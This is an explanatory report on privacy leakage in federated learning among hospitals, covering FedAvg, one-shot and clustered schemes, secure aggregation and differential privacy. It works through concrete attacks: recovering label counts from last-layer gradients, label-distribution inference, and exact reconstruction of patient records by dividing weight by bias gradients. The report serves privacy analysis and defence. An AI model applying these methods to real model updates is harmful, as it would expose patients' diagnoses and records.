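# Privacy leakage from model updates, label statistics and data subspaces in federated learning, and whether one-shot training reduces it

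## How hospitals train a model together, and what leaves each site

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several organisations or devices, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant trains on its own records and sends the result to a coordinator, which merges the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the approach at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to upload.

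Hospitals have taken up federated learning because a model that reads medical images improves with more, and more varied, images than one hospital usually has, but laws such as the GDPR in Europe and HIPAA in the United States restrict the pooling of patient data. Nazir and Kaleem (2023), in *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, review dozens of attempts. In one, federated models for classifying breast density beat models trained at single sites by 6.3% on average. In another, a federated model for detecting thyroid cancer, trained on 8,457 ultrasound images from six institutions, did about as well as one trained on the pooled images.

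The participants are called clients, and the coordinator is called the server. In medicine the clients are usually a small number of hospitals, each with many records. Researchers call this the cross-silo setting, as opposed to the cross-device setting, where the clients are phones. One of the hospitals can also act as the server (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*).

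The records stay on site, but each hospital sends out information computed from them. McMahan and colleagues note that this information can never exceed what is in the records, and is generally much less. That is a weak assurance, as an example in their own footnote shows. If a model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of a user's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, points out that plain federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

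### One round with three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals want a model that recognises pneumonia and tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Hospital A treats children and has 1,000 images. Hospital B is a general hospital with 3,000. Hospital C runs a large tuberculosis clinic and has 6,000, for a total of 10,000. A round of training begins when the server sends all three hospitals the current model, a long list of numbers called weights.

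In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each hospital runs the model on its own images and computes a gradient: for every weight, how fast the model's average error would rise if that weight went up a little. It sends the gradient to the server, which moves the weights the other way. Write wₜ for the weights in round t, gₖ for the gradient of hospital k, nₖ for its number of images, n for the total and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The update is then

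wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

Suppose a model weight is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients from A, B and C are 2, −1 and 1. The weighted average of the gradients is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.5, so the new model weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The hospitals could also take the step themselves. A would arrive at 0.30, B at 0.60 and C at 0.40, and the weighted average of those three numbers is again 0.45. Written this way, nothing obliges a hospital to stop after one step. This is the idea of federated averaging, or FedAvg. Each hospital makes E passes over its data (local epochs) in batches of B images, which comes to E·nₖ/B steps, and sends back its new weights wₜ₊₁ᵏ. The server averages them:

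wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₜ₊₁ᵏ

With five epochs and batches of 50, hospital A takes 100 steps before it sends anything and hospital C takes 600. FedSGD is the special case in which each hospital runs one epoch with its whole dataset as a single batch. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient steps.

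Sending weights instead of gradients protects privacy less than it may appear to, because the server can compute the difference between the weights it sent out and the ones that come back. If hospital A took one step, dividing that difference by the learning rate gives its exact gradient, (0.50 − 0.30)/0.1 = 2. After 600 steps, the same calculation gives a sum of many gradients, each computed at a slightly different model, so the link to any one image is less direct. This report calls either message a "model update". The hospital normally also sends its record count nₖ, which the server needs for the average.

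### Hospitals that differ, and training in groups

The three hospitals see different patients. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's records come from the same distribution, and non-IID otherwise. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) gives hospitals as an example of non-IID data, since they differ in patient demographics, medical conditions and data quality.

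*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classifies the differences between sites by splitting the joint distribution of images x and labels y into parts. In the example, hospital C has a far higher share of tuberculosis than A (label skew). Chests look small in A's images, perhaps because A uses a different make of scanner (feature skew). C has six times as many images as A (quantity skew). In two harder cases, the link between image and label differs. The same disease may look different at different sites, or two hospitals may put different labels on the same picture because their radiologists follow different conventions. In that last case no single model can be right for both hospitals, and some tailoring to the client may be essential.

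Even milder differences between hospitals' data do harm. In the worked example, B needed a higher weight (0.60) to fit its data, while A and C needed a lower one. The average went down, so B ended the round with a weight further from what its patients required. More local epochs widen the gap, because each hospital's weights move further in their own direction before the server averages them.

In clustered federated learning, the server groups clients with similar data and trains one model per group, typically with ordinary FedAvg. Many methods compare the clients' model updates to form the groups without seeing the data. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019), an early and influential version, relies on a mathematical result that once joint training reaches a stationary point, the cosine similarity between two clients' updates strongly indicates how similar their data are. Cosine similarity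 depends on the angle between two updates and ignores their magnitudes, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) have similarity 1, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have similarity 0. In other methods, each client works out its own group locally, as *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) describes.

Methods that compare weights produce meaningful groups only if locally trained weights encode the client's data distribution. In that case, the server also learns something about each hospital's patients, if only that two hospitals have similar ones. Some newer methods use a direct summary of the data instead of the updates. In PACFL, the method of *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles* (2022), each client sends two to five principal vectors, the main directions in which its data vary.

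### One upload, or one grouping

"One-shot" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

One-shot federated learning completes training in a single round. Guha, Talwalkar and Smith proposed it in *One-Shot Federated Learning* (2019) to save communication. Each client trains its model to completion and uploads it once. Averaging the weights of finished models is risky because, as McMahan and colleagues had shown, two networks trained from different random starts can average to a very bad one. They had also noted that in the worst case the average is no better than a model trained on one client's data. Guha and colleagues therefore kept the models separate and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The server chose which models to include by their score on local validation data, by the size of the client's dataset or at random. If it had unlabelled public data, it could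 also train one small model to imitate the ensemble (distillation). On handwriting, tweets and motion-sensor data, the approach improved on local models by 51.5% on average and came within 90.1% of a model trained on pooled data.

Later papers also argue for one-shot training on privacy grounds. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) notes that m clients training for n rounds send on the order of m × n messages, each of which could reveal something. Three hospitals training for 100 rounds would make 300 uploads, compared with three in one-shot training. This count doesn't measure how much each upload reveals, though, and a model trained to completion on one hospital's data may contain a good deal of information about that data. One-shot training can also reduce accuracy. *One-shot Federated Learning Methods* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when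 clients' data differ, later rounds can normally repair a poor merge, but one-shot training has no later rounds.

In one-shot clustering, the server groups the clients once, but training still takes many rounds. Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning*, start with ordinary joint training. In each early round, the server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients' updates and combines the distances into one number, the "clustering temperature". They expect this number to rise at first and then fall as the model begins to converge, and they treat the turn as the earliest suitable moment to group the clients. Each group then trains its own model over the remaining rounds. A follow-up, *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025), also groups the clients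 once, early in training. The three hospitals would therefore still send about 300 updates in 100 rounds. Under PACFL, they would also send three sets of principal vectors before training starts.

### What a hospital may send, and who might look

Across these schemes, six kinds of message matter here.

| Message | Content | When it leaves the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How the error changes with each weight, averaged over the hospital's records | Every round of FedSGD |
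| Weights | The model after local training | Every round of FedAvg; once in one-shot learning |
| Label counts | Number of records with each diagnosis | Usually once |
| Principal vectors | A few main directions of the data | Once, before grouping |
| Synthetic images | Artificial images that imitate or condense the real ones | Usually once, in one-shot schemes |
| Transformed records | The hospital's own records, row by row, after a private dimension reduction | Once |

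Label counts are useful for weighting the models in an ensemble. If a hospital has seen thousands of tuberculosis cases, its model should count for more in predicting tuberculosis. Some one-shot methods weight the models by local label distributions for this reason, according to *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning* (2024).

How much a message exposes depends on who can read it. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies the messages it receives. For example, a software company might run the training correctly and keep a copy of every update. Research usually assumes this kind of attacker, partly because nobody would notice it. A malicious server also tampers with the training. It can change the model it sends to one hospital so that the hospital's reply reveals more, or it can cut a hospital off from the others and train with it alone.

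Another client is a weaker observer because it normally receives only the merged model. In the FedSGD example, hospital A can still recover the weighted average of 0.5 from two successive models. If it knows the record counts, it can subtract its own share of 0.2 to get the combined contribution of B and C, 0.3. If the federation had only two hospitals, this would give A the other hospital's exact update. A dishonest client can also upload an altered model so that the others' updates reveal more. An eavesdropper outside the federation may intercept messages in transit but cannot alter them. Encrypted connections protect against the eavesdropper, but not against the server or the other hospitals.

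### Four kinds of leakage

An observer might learn a hospital's label distribution, which is the share of each diagnosis in its data. For example, the server's operator might work out from hospital C's message that 40% of C's X-rays show tuberculosis.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes property inference as learning global information about the training data, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute. For example, the operator might find that most of hospital B's patients belong to one ethnic group, even though the model predicts lung disease. Strictly speaking, the label distribution is one such property, but it deserves a separate name because labels shape the gradients so directly and some schemes send the distribution outright.

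Unlike these two, membership inference concerns a named person. The observer already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For example, an insurer that holds a customer's X-ray could learn that it was among the images of C's tuberculosis patients. NIST gives a similar example of a study of people with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. Bai and colleagues distinguish finding that a record is somewhere in the federation from finding which client holds it. The second shows where a patient was treated, and so perhaps roughly where they live.

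In reconstruction, the observer recovers a record they didn't already have. For example, an observer at the server could use A's gradient to rebuild an X-ray of one of A's child patients. Some methods produce only a typical image for a class, such as an average chest X-ray with tuberculosis. NIST distinguishes this from recovering the training data, which matters to patients because a typical image may not reveal any one person's X-ray.

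Researchers often score membership tests by their attack AUC (area under the curve): the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Suppose an attack scores three patients who were in the data 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three who were not 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one member and one non-member. The member scores higher in eight of them, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the attack AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. (Medical papers also use AUC for how well a model diagnoses, where a high value is good news.)

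An average of this kind can hide serious harm to a few people. If an attack identifies ten of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random about the other 990, its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. That looks harmless, even though the attack has exposed ten patients. Careful studies therefore also report how many members an attack finds while wrongly identifying very few non-members.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

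Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' messages and nothing else about them. It suits FedAvg well because the server needs only sums, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observes. In the SecAgg protocol, which *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) summarises, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 2, 7 and 5, and add modulo 100. A and B agree on 31, A and C on 12, and B and C on 45. A sends 2 + 31 + 12 = 45. B sends 7 − 31 + 45 = 21. C sends 5 − 12 − 45, which is 48 modulo 100. Each number alone looks random, but their sum is 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the same as 2 + 7 + 5. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

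With secure aggregation, the server still sees the sum of the updates, and a sum over three hospitals hides much less than one over a thousand phones. If hospital A colludes with the server, they can subtract A's update and see the sum of B's and C's. Secure aggregation also makes clustering harder, because the server cannot compare individual updates when it sees only their total. *Clustered Federated Learning* claims that its clustering can preserve privacy, but the server must then get the similarities between updates another way.

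Differential privacy (DP) limits what the result itself gives away. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing the unit cannot make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Procedures usually achieve this by limiting how much each unit can contribute and then adding random noise. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with δ = 0 an attacker who starts from even odds about whether a patient is in the data can be right at most 73% of the time. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000 and the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, though actual attacks may succeed far less often than it allows. Large values are still common. NIST notes that the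 2020 US census release used 19.61. The guarantee also weakens with each release, so a hospital that sends 100 noisy updates has a weaker guarantee than one that sends a single update with the same noise.

If the server adds the noise, the published model is private, but the hospitals must trust the server. If each hospital instead adds enough noise before sending its update, the hospitals don't need to trust the server, but the model is less accurate. As a compromise, each hospital can add a little noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the sum of the updates, where the combined noise is sufficient.

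The "unit" in the definition determines whom the guarantee protects. Under record-level DP, D and D′ differ in one record, so the output would look nearly the same with or without a given X-ray. Under client-level DP, they differ in all of one client's data. Client-level DP suits phones, since a phone holds one person's data. Where the clients are organisations, a record usually corresponds to a person, so *DP-BREM* (2023) aims for record-level DP. However, a patient with four X-rays counts as four records, and a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 4 for that patient.

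Record-level DP bounds membership inference and reconstruction, but it does little against property inference, because the share of tuberculosis among C's 6,000 images barely depends on any single image. Client-level DP would hide that share too, but C holds 60% of the data in a federation of three, and the noise needed to hide whether it took part would leave little to learn from. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) calls client-level DP too stringent for silos with large datasets and adds that participants in different jurisdictions may need different levels of protection. Its alternative, silo-specific sample-level DP, protects single records and lets each hospital k set its own εₖ and δₖ.

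## Diagnosis labels: inferred from a model update or sent as counts

Some federated learning schemes require each hospital to tell the server how many of its patients have each diagnosis. In the others, the server can often calculate these counts from a model update, because labels affect the gradient of a classifier's last layer in a simple and predictable way. The counts have commercial value even when they identify nobody. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare institution that infers how common a disease is elsewhere, stockpiles the medicine and manipulates its price.

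### The arithmetic of the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an X-ray into a list of features, h. The last layer turns those features into one score per diagnosis. The score for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a single number, the bias. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the true diagnosis is r, the loss is

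L = −log pᵣ = −zᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ. The derivative of the first term is −1 if i is the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The bias is added directly to the score, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both, which is pᵢ − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for every other class.

Now average over a batch of B images, Nᵢ of which belong to class i. Write p̄ᵢ for the average probability that the model gives to class i across the batch, and gᵢ for the averaged gradient. Then

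gᵢ = p̄ᵢ − Nᵢ/B, and so Nᵢ = B × (p̄ᵢ − gᵢ)

Suppose a hospital trains a newly initialized model for one step on 30 X-rays that show pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. The model starts by giving each class a probability of about 1/3. The server receives bias gradients of −0.3 for pneumonia, 0.1 for tuberculosis and 0.2 for neither. It can then calculate that 30 × (1/3 + 0.3) = 19 X-rays show pneumonia, 30 × (1/3 − 0.1) = 7 show tuberculosis and 30 × (1/3 − 0.2) = 4 show neither.

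Only one of the three gradients is negative, although all three classes are present. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) points out that a negative gradient proves that its class occurs in the batch, but a class can also be present when its gradient is positive.

The server has the gradients, and it has B because hospitals normally report their record counts. It has to estimate p̄ᵢ, which depends on images it doesn't have. Any error in that estimate carries over in full to the estimate of the class's share. An error of three percentage points is about one patient in a batch of 30, but 180 patients in hospital C's 6,000.

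If a model has no bias in the last layer, an attacker can use the gradients of the weights instead. For one image, the gradient of wᵢ is the gradient the bias would have, multiplied by the features h. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, review attacks that add up the entries of this gradient for each class and divide by the average feature total of the batch. The result is exact only if every image has the same feature total.

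*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) started this line of attack. An earlier method, Deep Leakage from Gradients, adjusted a random image and label until they produced the observed gradient, but it often arrived at the wrong label. *iDLG* showed that for a single image the gradient of the true class always lies between −1 and 0 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so the negative sign identifies the label. Over 1,000 runs with untrained networks, this rule found the right label every time on handwritten digits, small photographs in 100 classes and the faces of 5,749 people. The earlier method was right 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1% of the time, respectively.

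The rule works for any network at any stage of training, but it needs the gradient of a single image. Hospitals send gradients averaged over many images, so later attacks estimate the number of images in each class.

### When the server sees only trained weights

Under FedAvg, a hospital takes many training steps before returning its model, so the server can work out only a sum of gradients, each with its own p̄ᵢ. Because the server has only the first and last models, *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) estimates the values of p̄ᵢ in between by interpolation, based on the observation that a model's average predictions usually change smoothly during training.

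For example, a hospital might take ten training steps, after which the change in the tuberculosis bias implies an average gradient of −0.10. The server runs both the starting model and the returned model on some X-rays of its own, or even on random inputs. The starting model gives tuberculosis an average probability of 0.30, and the returned model gives it 0.50. The server uses the midpoint, 0.40, as the typical probability during training and estimates that tuberculosis makes up 0.40 + 0.10 = 50% of the hospital's images.

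Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, replace this rough average with a simulation. The server needs a small labelled dataset of its own, which it uses to measure how much probability the model gives to each wrong class for images of each true class, a quantity they call erroneous confidence. The expected change in each bias is then a linear function of the unknown label counts, so the server can estimate the counts by least squares. If the hospital trained for several epochs, the server guesses the counts, simulates how the model would have changed, compares the result with the model the hospital returned, and corrects its guess. They found that five corrections were enough.

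They tested the method on images of house numbers and everyday photographs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. On untrained models it recovered at least 99.6% of the labels after one local epoch and at least 90% after ten. Clients with uneven data were no safer. On one set of photographs, the method recovered 96% of labels from the most uneven clients and 93% from the most even ones. Cutting the server's own dataset from 100 images per class to five lowered recovery by at most about three percentage points. The attack was less effective once the global model reached 80% accuracy, recovering only about 80% of labels, because an accurate model makes few errors and its gradients shrink towards zero.

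Zhu and colleagues conclude that label inference has not worked well when clients train for several epochs with batches of more than about 50 images. They also object that Chen and Vikalo's method treats every local step as if it used the same batch. The numbers above go against the first claim, at least for untrained models. The second has some merit, because each epoch in Chen and Vikalo's equations consists of a single batch, so ten epochs are ten steps. Hospital C, with 6,000 images, five epochs and batches of 50, takes 600 steps. Chen and Vikalo's result is therefore good evidence about short local training early in a project, but much weaker evidence about a hospital that trains for hours on its whole archive.

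Secure aggregation should help because the server would see only one combined update. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a small test of this with sketches in ten classes and a pretrained model in which only the last layer was trained. Each client took one step. With one client, the server recovered 87.5% of the label counts. With five or ten clients it recovered 75.0%, worse than the 80.0% it would have got by assuming equal counts. The exact percentages mean little because the ten clients had only 56 sketches between them. Even a perfect attack on a combined update, though, would reveal the counts of the whole federation, not those of one hospital. Encrypting only part of each update is less reliable, since *GDBR* (2024) describes how a server can approximate the last layer's gradients from the other layers.

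### Training an attack on simulated hospitals

A server can also infer a hospital's label mix without solving for the counts. It simulates hospitals whose label mixes it knows, observes how their models behave, and trains a second model to predict the label mix from that behaviour. Researchers call this label distribution inference because it estimates each label's share of the data.

To compare such attacks we need a measure of how far an estimated distribution q is from the true one p. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

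TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the estimated class proportions match the true ones and 1 when the two have no class in common. If the true proportions are 40% tuberculosis, 20% pneumonia and 40% neither, and the server estimates 35%, 25% and 40%, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05, meaning the server has put 5% of the patients in the wrong class.

If the target client does not report how many records it has, Ma and colleagues first estimate the number. The server trains a virtual client on datasets of different sizes until the length of its gradient matches the target's. It then creates 1,200 virtual clients with various label mixes and 3,000 to 5,000 records each, using 900 for training and 300 for testing. After every round, the server records how accurate each virtual client's model is on each class. A model that has seen few examples of a class tends to do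 badly on new examples of it, so the pattern of accuracy over time reflects the client's label mix. A neural network for sequences learns to estimate each class's share of the records from that pattern, and the server applies it to the real client's uploads.

*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) attacks graph neural networks, which learn from linked records, such as papers that cite one another. The server simulates federations on a dataset similar to the clients' own, giving some simulated clients an equal mix of classes, some a random mix, some a single class, and some a mix with classes missing. It collects the change in each simulated client's last layer over 50 rounds and trains a small network to predict the share of each class in a client's data from those changes.

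In federated distillation, clients send their models' predictions for public images picked by the server, rather than weights or gradients, and learn from the combined predictions. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) shows that these predictions still expose a client's label mix. In its attack, the server chooses the same number of public images from every class and averages the target's predictions. An unbiased model should give every class the same average probability, but a model favours the classes it has seen most, so the server uses the averages as an estimate of the client's label distribution. For example, when shown pictures of horses, a model trained mostly on cats and trucks gave "horse" an average probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07.

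The results in the table are on a common scale. Researchers usually create uneven clients by drawing label shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 10 the clients have similar label shares, and at α = 0.1 a client may have most of its data in one or two classes. Decaf, an earlier attack, uses the last layer.

| Attack | What the server uses | Test data | Error (TV) | Error of the comparison |
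|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy of the uploaded models on each class | Facial expressions, α = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 (Decaf) |
| Ma and colleagues | Same | News articles, α = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 (Decaf) |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | Changes in the last layer | Citation network, random mix | 0.05 | 0.29 (guessing) |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | Same | Citation network, one class per client | 0.60 | 0.47 (guessing) |
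| Shi and colleagues | Predictions on public images | Photographs, α = 1 | about 0.15 | about 0.40 (guessing) |
| Shi and colleagues | Same | Photographs, α = 0.1 | about 0.15 | about 0.75 (guessing) |

For an ordinary mix of classes, a server can often estimate that mix to within about 5%. This may not extend to clients with a single class, which differ most from other clients. On those clients (fourth row), the Fed-Listing attack did worse than a random guess by this measure on two of four datasets. A children's hospital or a tuberculosis clinic might resemble single-class clients. Decaf was slightly more accurate than Ma and colleagues' method on handwritten digits with nearly equal classes.

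None of these experiments used patient records. The PubMed citation network contains scientific papers in three classes. Every attack except Shi and colleagues' needs realistic data of the right kind, which a server in a medical project may not have. When Nakarmi and colleagues gave their attack computer-generated data instead, the error on the random mix rose from 0.05 to 0.14, still half the error of guessing.

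A server that breaks the protocol by altering the model can estimate the label distribution far more accurately. *EC-LDA* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the earlier approximation that every record has the same feature total. These totals vary a lot in graph networks, which makes the estimate inaccurate. The server therefore shrinks the model's weights before sending it out, so that the totals become nearly equal and the formula nearly exact. The estimated and true distributions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 on six graph datasets. Nakarmi and colleagues argue that clients could detect such tampering and that it harms the shared model. To limit the harm, the server in *EC-LDA* keeps a copy of the original model and restores it afterwards, so each attack wastes one round of training.

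Adding noise to the updates weakens these attacks but also makes the model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues added more noise by lowering ε from 40 to 1, the attack's error rose from 0.06 to 0.13 and the model's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 50.46%. Shi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to each gradient. Their strongest noise cut the clients' accuracy from 59% to 21%, and the attack still did much better than guessing. This fits the limits of record-level differential privacy, which hides individual patients but not the mix of diagnoses.

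### Schemes that send the counts

Some schemes collect label information directly. One-shot ensembles use it to weight their models, and clustering methods use it to find hospitals with similar patients. The clustering method FedDAG uses class frequencies. The one-shot scheme DC-CFL goes further and sends a label for every record.

*Analytic Personalized Federated Meta-Learning* (2025) groups clients, here hospitals, by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on a summary of each client's labels. The paper notes that the plain sum of the label vectors could reveal private information, so each client divides the sum by its total and multiplies the result by an encoding matrix before sending it. The division hides the hospital's size, and the encoding makes its label mix harder to read at a glance. These steps cannot hide much more, because the grouping only works if hospitals with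 similar mixes get similar codes. A server that knows one hospital's mix can therefore infer that the others in its group have similar mixes. If the server also has the matrix, it can try to undo the encoding.

Judging by the attacks above, a hospital reveals more by sending its counts than the server could infer from its model updates. An error of 0.05 in a hospital with 6,000 images leaves 300 of them in the wrong class. Counts have no error, and the server receives them before training begins, without needing a labelled dataset or simulation. The difference is probably greatest in one-shot training, where the server has no series of updates to study. Even then, the server can estimate the counts by running a finished model on a balanced set of public images, as Shi and colleagues do. Their attack was about as accurate in one round as in any other.

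Exactness matters most for rare diseases. Suppose three of hospital C's 6,000 patients have an uncommon lung disease, a share of 0.05%. An attack on the model update with a total error of 0.05 could put that share at zero or at several percent, so it cannot distinguish three patients from none. The count sent to the server is exactly 3. In a small town, three people may be easy to find, and someone at the server who already knows two of them learns that there is exactly one more.

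Comparing two exact counts from different dates can reveal a patient's diagnosis even when neither count is small. Suppose a hospital sends 2,400 cases of pneumonia, 3,597 of tuberculosis and 3 of the rare disease on 1 March, then 2,400, 3,597 and 4 on 1 April. One patient has joined, and anyone who sees both sets of counts and knows who joined can work out the diagnosis. If the pneumonia count had risen instead, the new patient's diagnosis would be just as exposed, even though 2,400 others share it. Most schemes avoid this problem by collecting counts only once, but it remains for a hospital that retrains its model every month or joins two projects with the same operator.

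Secure aggregation can hide each hospital's label counts when a scheme needs only the totals for the whole federation. But grouping hospitals and weighting their models both require each hospital's own counts.

### Adding noise to a label histogram

A hospital can protect patients by adding random noise to each count before it sends the list of counts, called a histogram. The amount of noise depends on how much one patient can change the histogram. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses the standard measure, L1 sensitivity, which is the largest total change that one record can cause. Adding a patient raises one count by one and leaves the others unchanged, so the sensitivity is 1.

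The usual noise follows the Laplace distribution with scale b, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). If the true count moves by one, the probability of any particular noisy result changes by a factor of at most exp(1/b). With b = 1 that factor is e, which is the definition of ε = 1. For another value of ε, the hospital sets b to 1/ε. (Some papers treat two datasets as neighbours if one patient's record is replaced by another's. A replacement can lower one count and raise another, so the sensitivity is 2, and noise of scale 1 gives only ε = 2.)

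The variance of Laplace noise is 2b², so at scale 1 the typical size of the noise, its standard deviation, is √2, or about 1.4 patients. In a hospital with 500 patients that moves a share by 1.4/500, or about 0.3 percentage points. Say the true counts are 300, 197 and 3, and the random draws are +1.2, −0.7 and +1.9. The server receives 301.2, 196.3 and 4.9. As fractions of 500, the shares have moved by 0.24, 0.14 and 0.38 percentage points, and the total variation distance from the truth is 0.004. (Strictly, the hospital should keep the exact total of 500 to itself as well, since a total that goes up by one shows that somebody has joined.)

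Two hospitals that belong in different groups may differ by 0.2 or more, so an error of 0.004 will hardly ever put one in the wrong group. The margin is smaller for small hospitals and long lists of diagnoses. On average, noise of scale b moves a histogram with K classes and n patients by a total variation distance of about K × b / (2n). With b = 1 and 500 patients, this distance is 0.003 for three classes and 0.1 for 100 classes.

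In *SGFusion* (2025), users in a geographical area each send a noisy label histogram to a nearby device, which adds them up. The paper reports only a marginal loss in model performance, because much of the noise cancels in the sum. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (2026) adds the same Laplace noise, of scale 1/ε, to counts of patients whose measurements fall in a given range, and the server then sums these counts across hospitals. Little of the noise cancels with three hospitals, but each hospital's counts are large enough that this matters little.

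With the noise, a true count of 3 might arrive as 1.6 or 4.4, so the server can't tell whether the hospital has three patients with the rare disease or four. The March and April histograms each have fresh noise, so the difference between them no longer reveals the new patient's diagnosis. But the guarantee weakens to ε = 2 for patients who are in both histograms, and it would weaken to ε = 12 after a year of monthly reports.

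The same noise barely hides the hospital's overall case mix, so the server still learns that about 60% of the patients have pneumonia. The guarantee weakens with the number of records it has to cover, as it did for the patient with four X-rays. To hide a difference of 100 tuberculosis patients, an ε of 1 per patient amounts to an ε of 100, which is no meaningful guarantee. If the hospital used noise of scale 100 instead, the typical error would be 141 patients out of 500, or 28 percentage points on every share, and the histogram would be useless for grouping.

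*Fed-BRDECS* (Park, Klabjan and colleagues, 2026) avoids sending counts because they reveal the make-up of each client's data. Its method sorts unlabelled records into clusters. The standard algorithm for this requires each client to report roughly how many of its records fall into each cluster, and *Fed-BRDECS* replaces that step with a training objective that each client can calculate from its own records. Clients still upload their model weights and the centres of their local clusters, so a server could still try to infer the mix of patients from these.

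## Patients' records: reconstruction and membership tests on model updates

A model update can expose individual patients' data as well as a hospital's mix of diagnoses. For some networks, the server can calculate a patient's record exactly by division. For others, it must search for an image that would produce a similar update, and the result ranges from a near-copy to a blur. Even a server that can't rebuild any record may be able to check whether a scan it already has was in a hospital's training data.

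### Reading a record from one layer

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies the whole input x by a list of weights w and adds a bias b, which gives z = w · x + b. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the first weight slightly changes z in proportion to x₁, the first entry of the record, so the gradient for that weight is c × x₁. The gradient for the bias is c itself, as in a classifier's last layer. Dividing one by the other removes c:

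weight gradient ÷ bias gradient = (c · x) ÷ c = x

Suppose a patient's record consists of a temperature of 38.5, a pulse of 90 and an oxygen level of 94, and c is −0.2. The hospital sends weight gradients of −7.7, −18 and −18.8 and a bias gradient of −0.2. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 38.5, 90 and 94. The server doesn't need to know the diagnosis, and the later layers don't matter as long as c is not zero.

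When the batch has more than one patient, the weight gradient is the sum of cᵢ · xᵢ over the patients, the bias gradient is the sum of the cᵢ, and their ratio is a mixture of several records. However, many networks apply a function called ReLU after the layer, which turns negative values of z into zero, so a patient whose z is negative at a neuron contributes nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio at that neuron is still that patient's exact record.

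Neurons that respond to only one record become rare as batches grow. In an earlier attack, the server chose the weights to produce as many of these neurons as possible, yet it recovered only about half of a batch of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got past this limit by subtracting the contributions of records already recovered. Suppose one neuron responds only to patient P, a second to P and Q, and a third to P, Q and R. The server recovers P's record from the first neuron, works out what P contributed to the other two, and subtracts it. This leaves only Q at the second neuron, and subtracting Q's contribution from the third then leaves only R.

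With this method, a server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single FedSGD gradient. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data. Each recovered record came with its correct label. The calculation that finds the label also checks whether the record is genuine, so the server doesn't need to compare it with the original.

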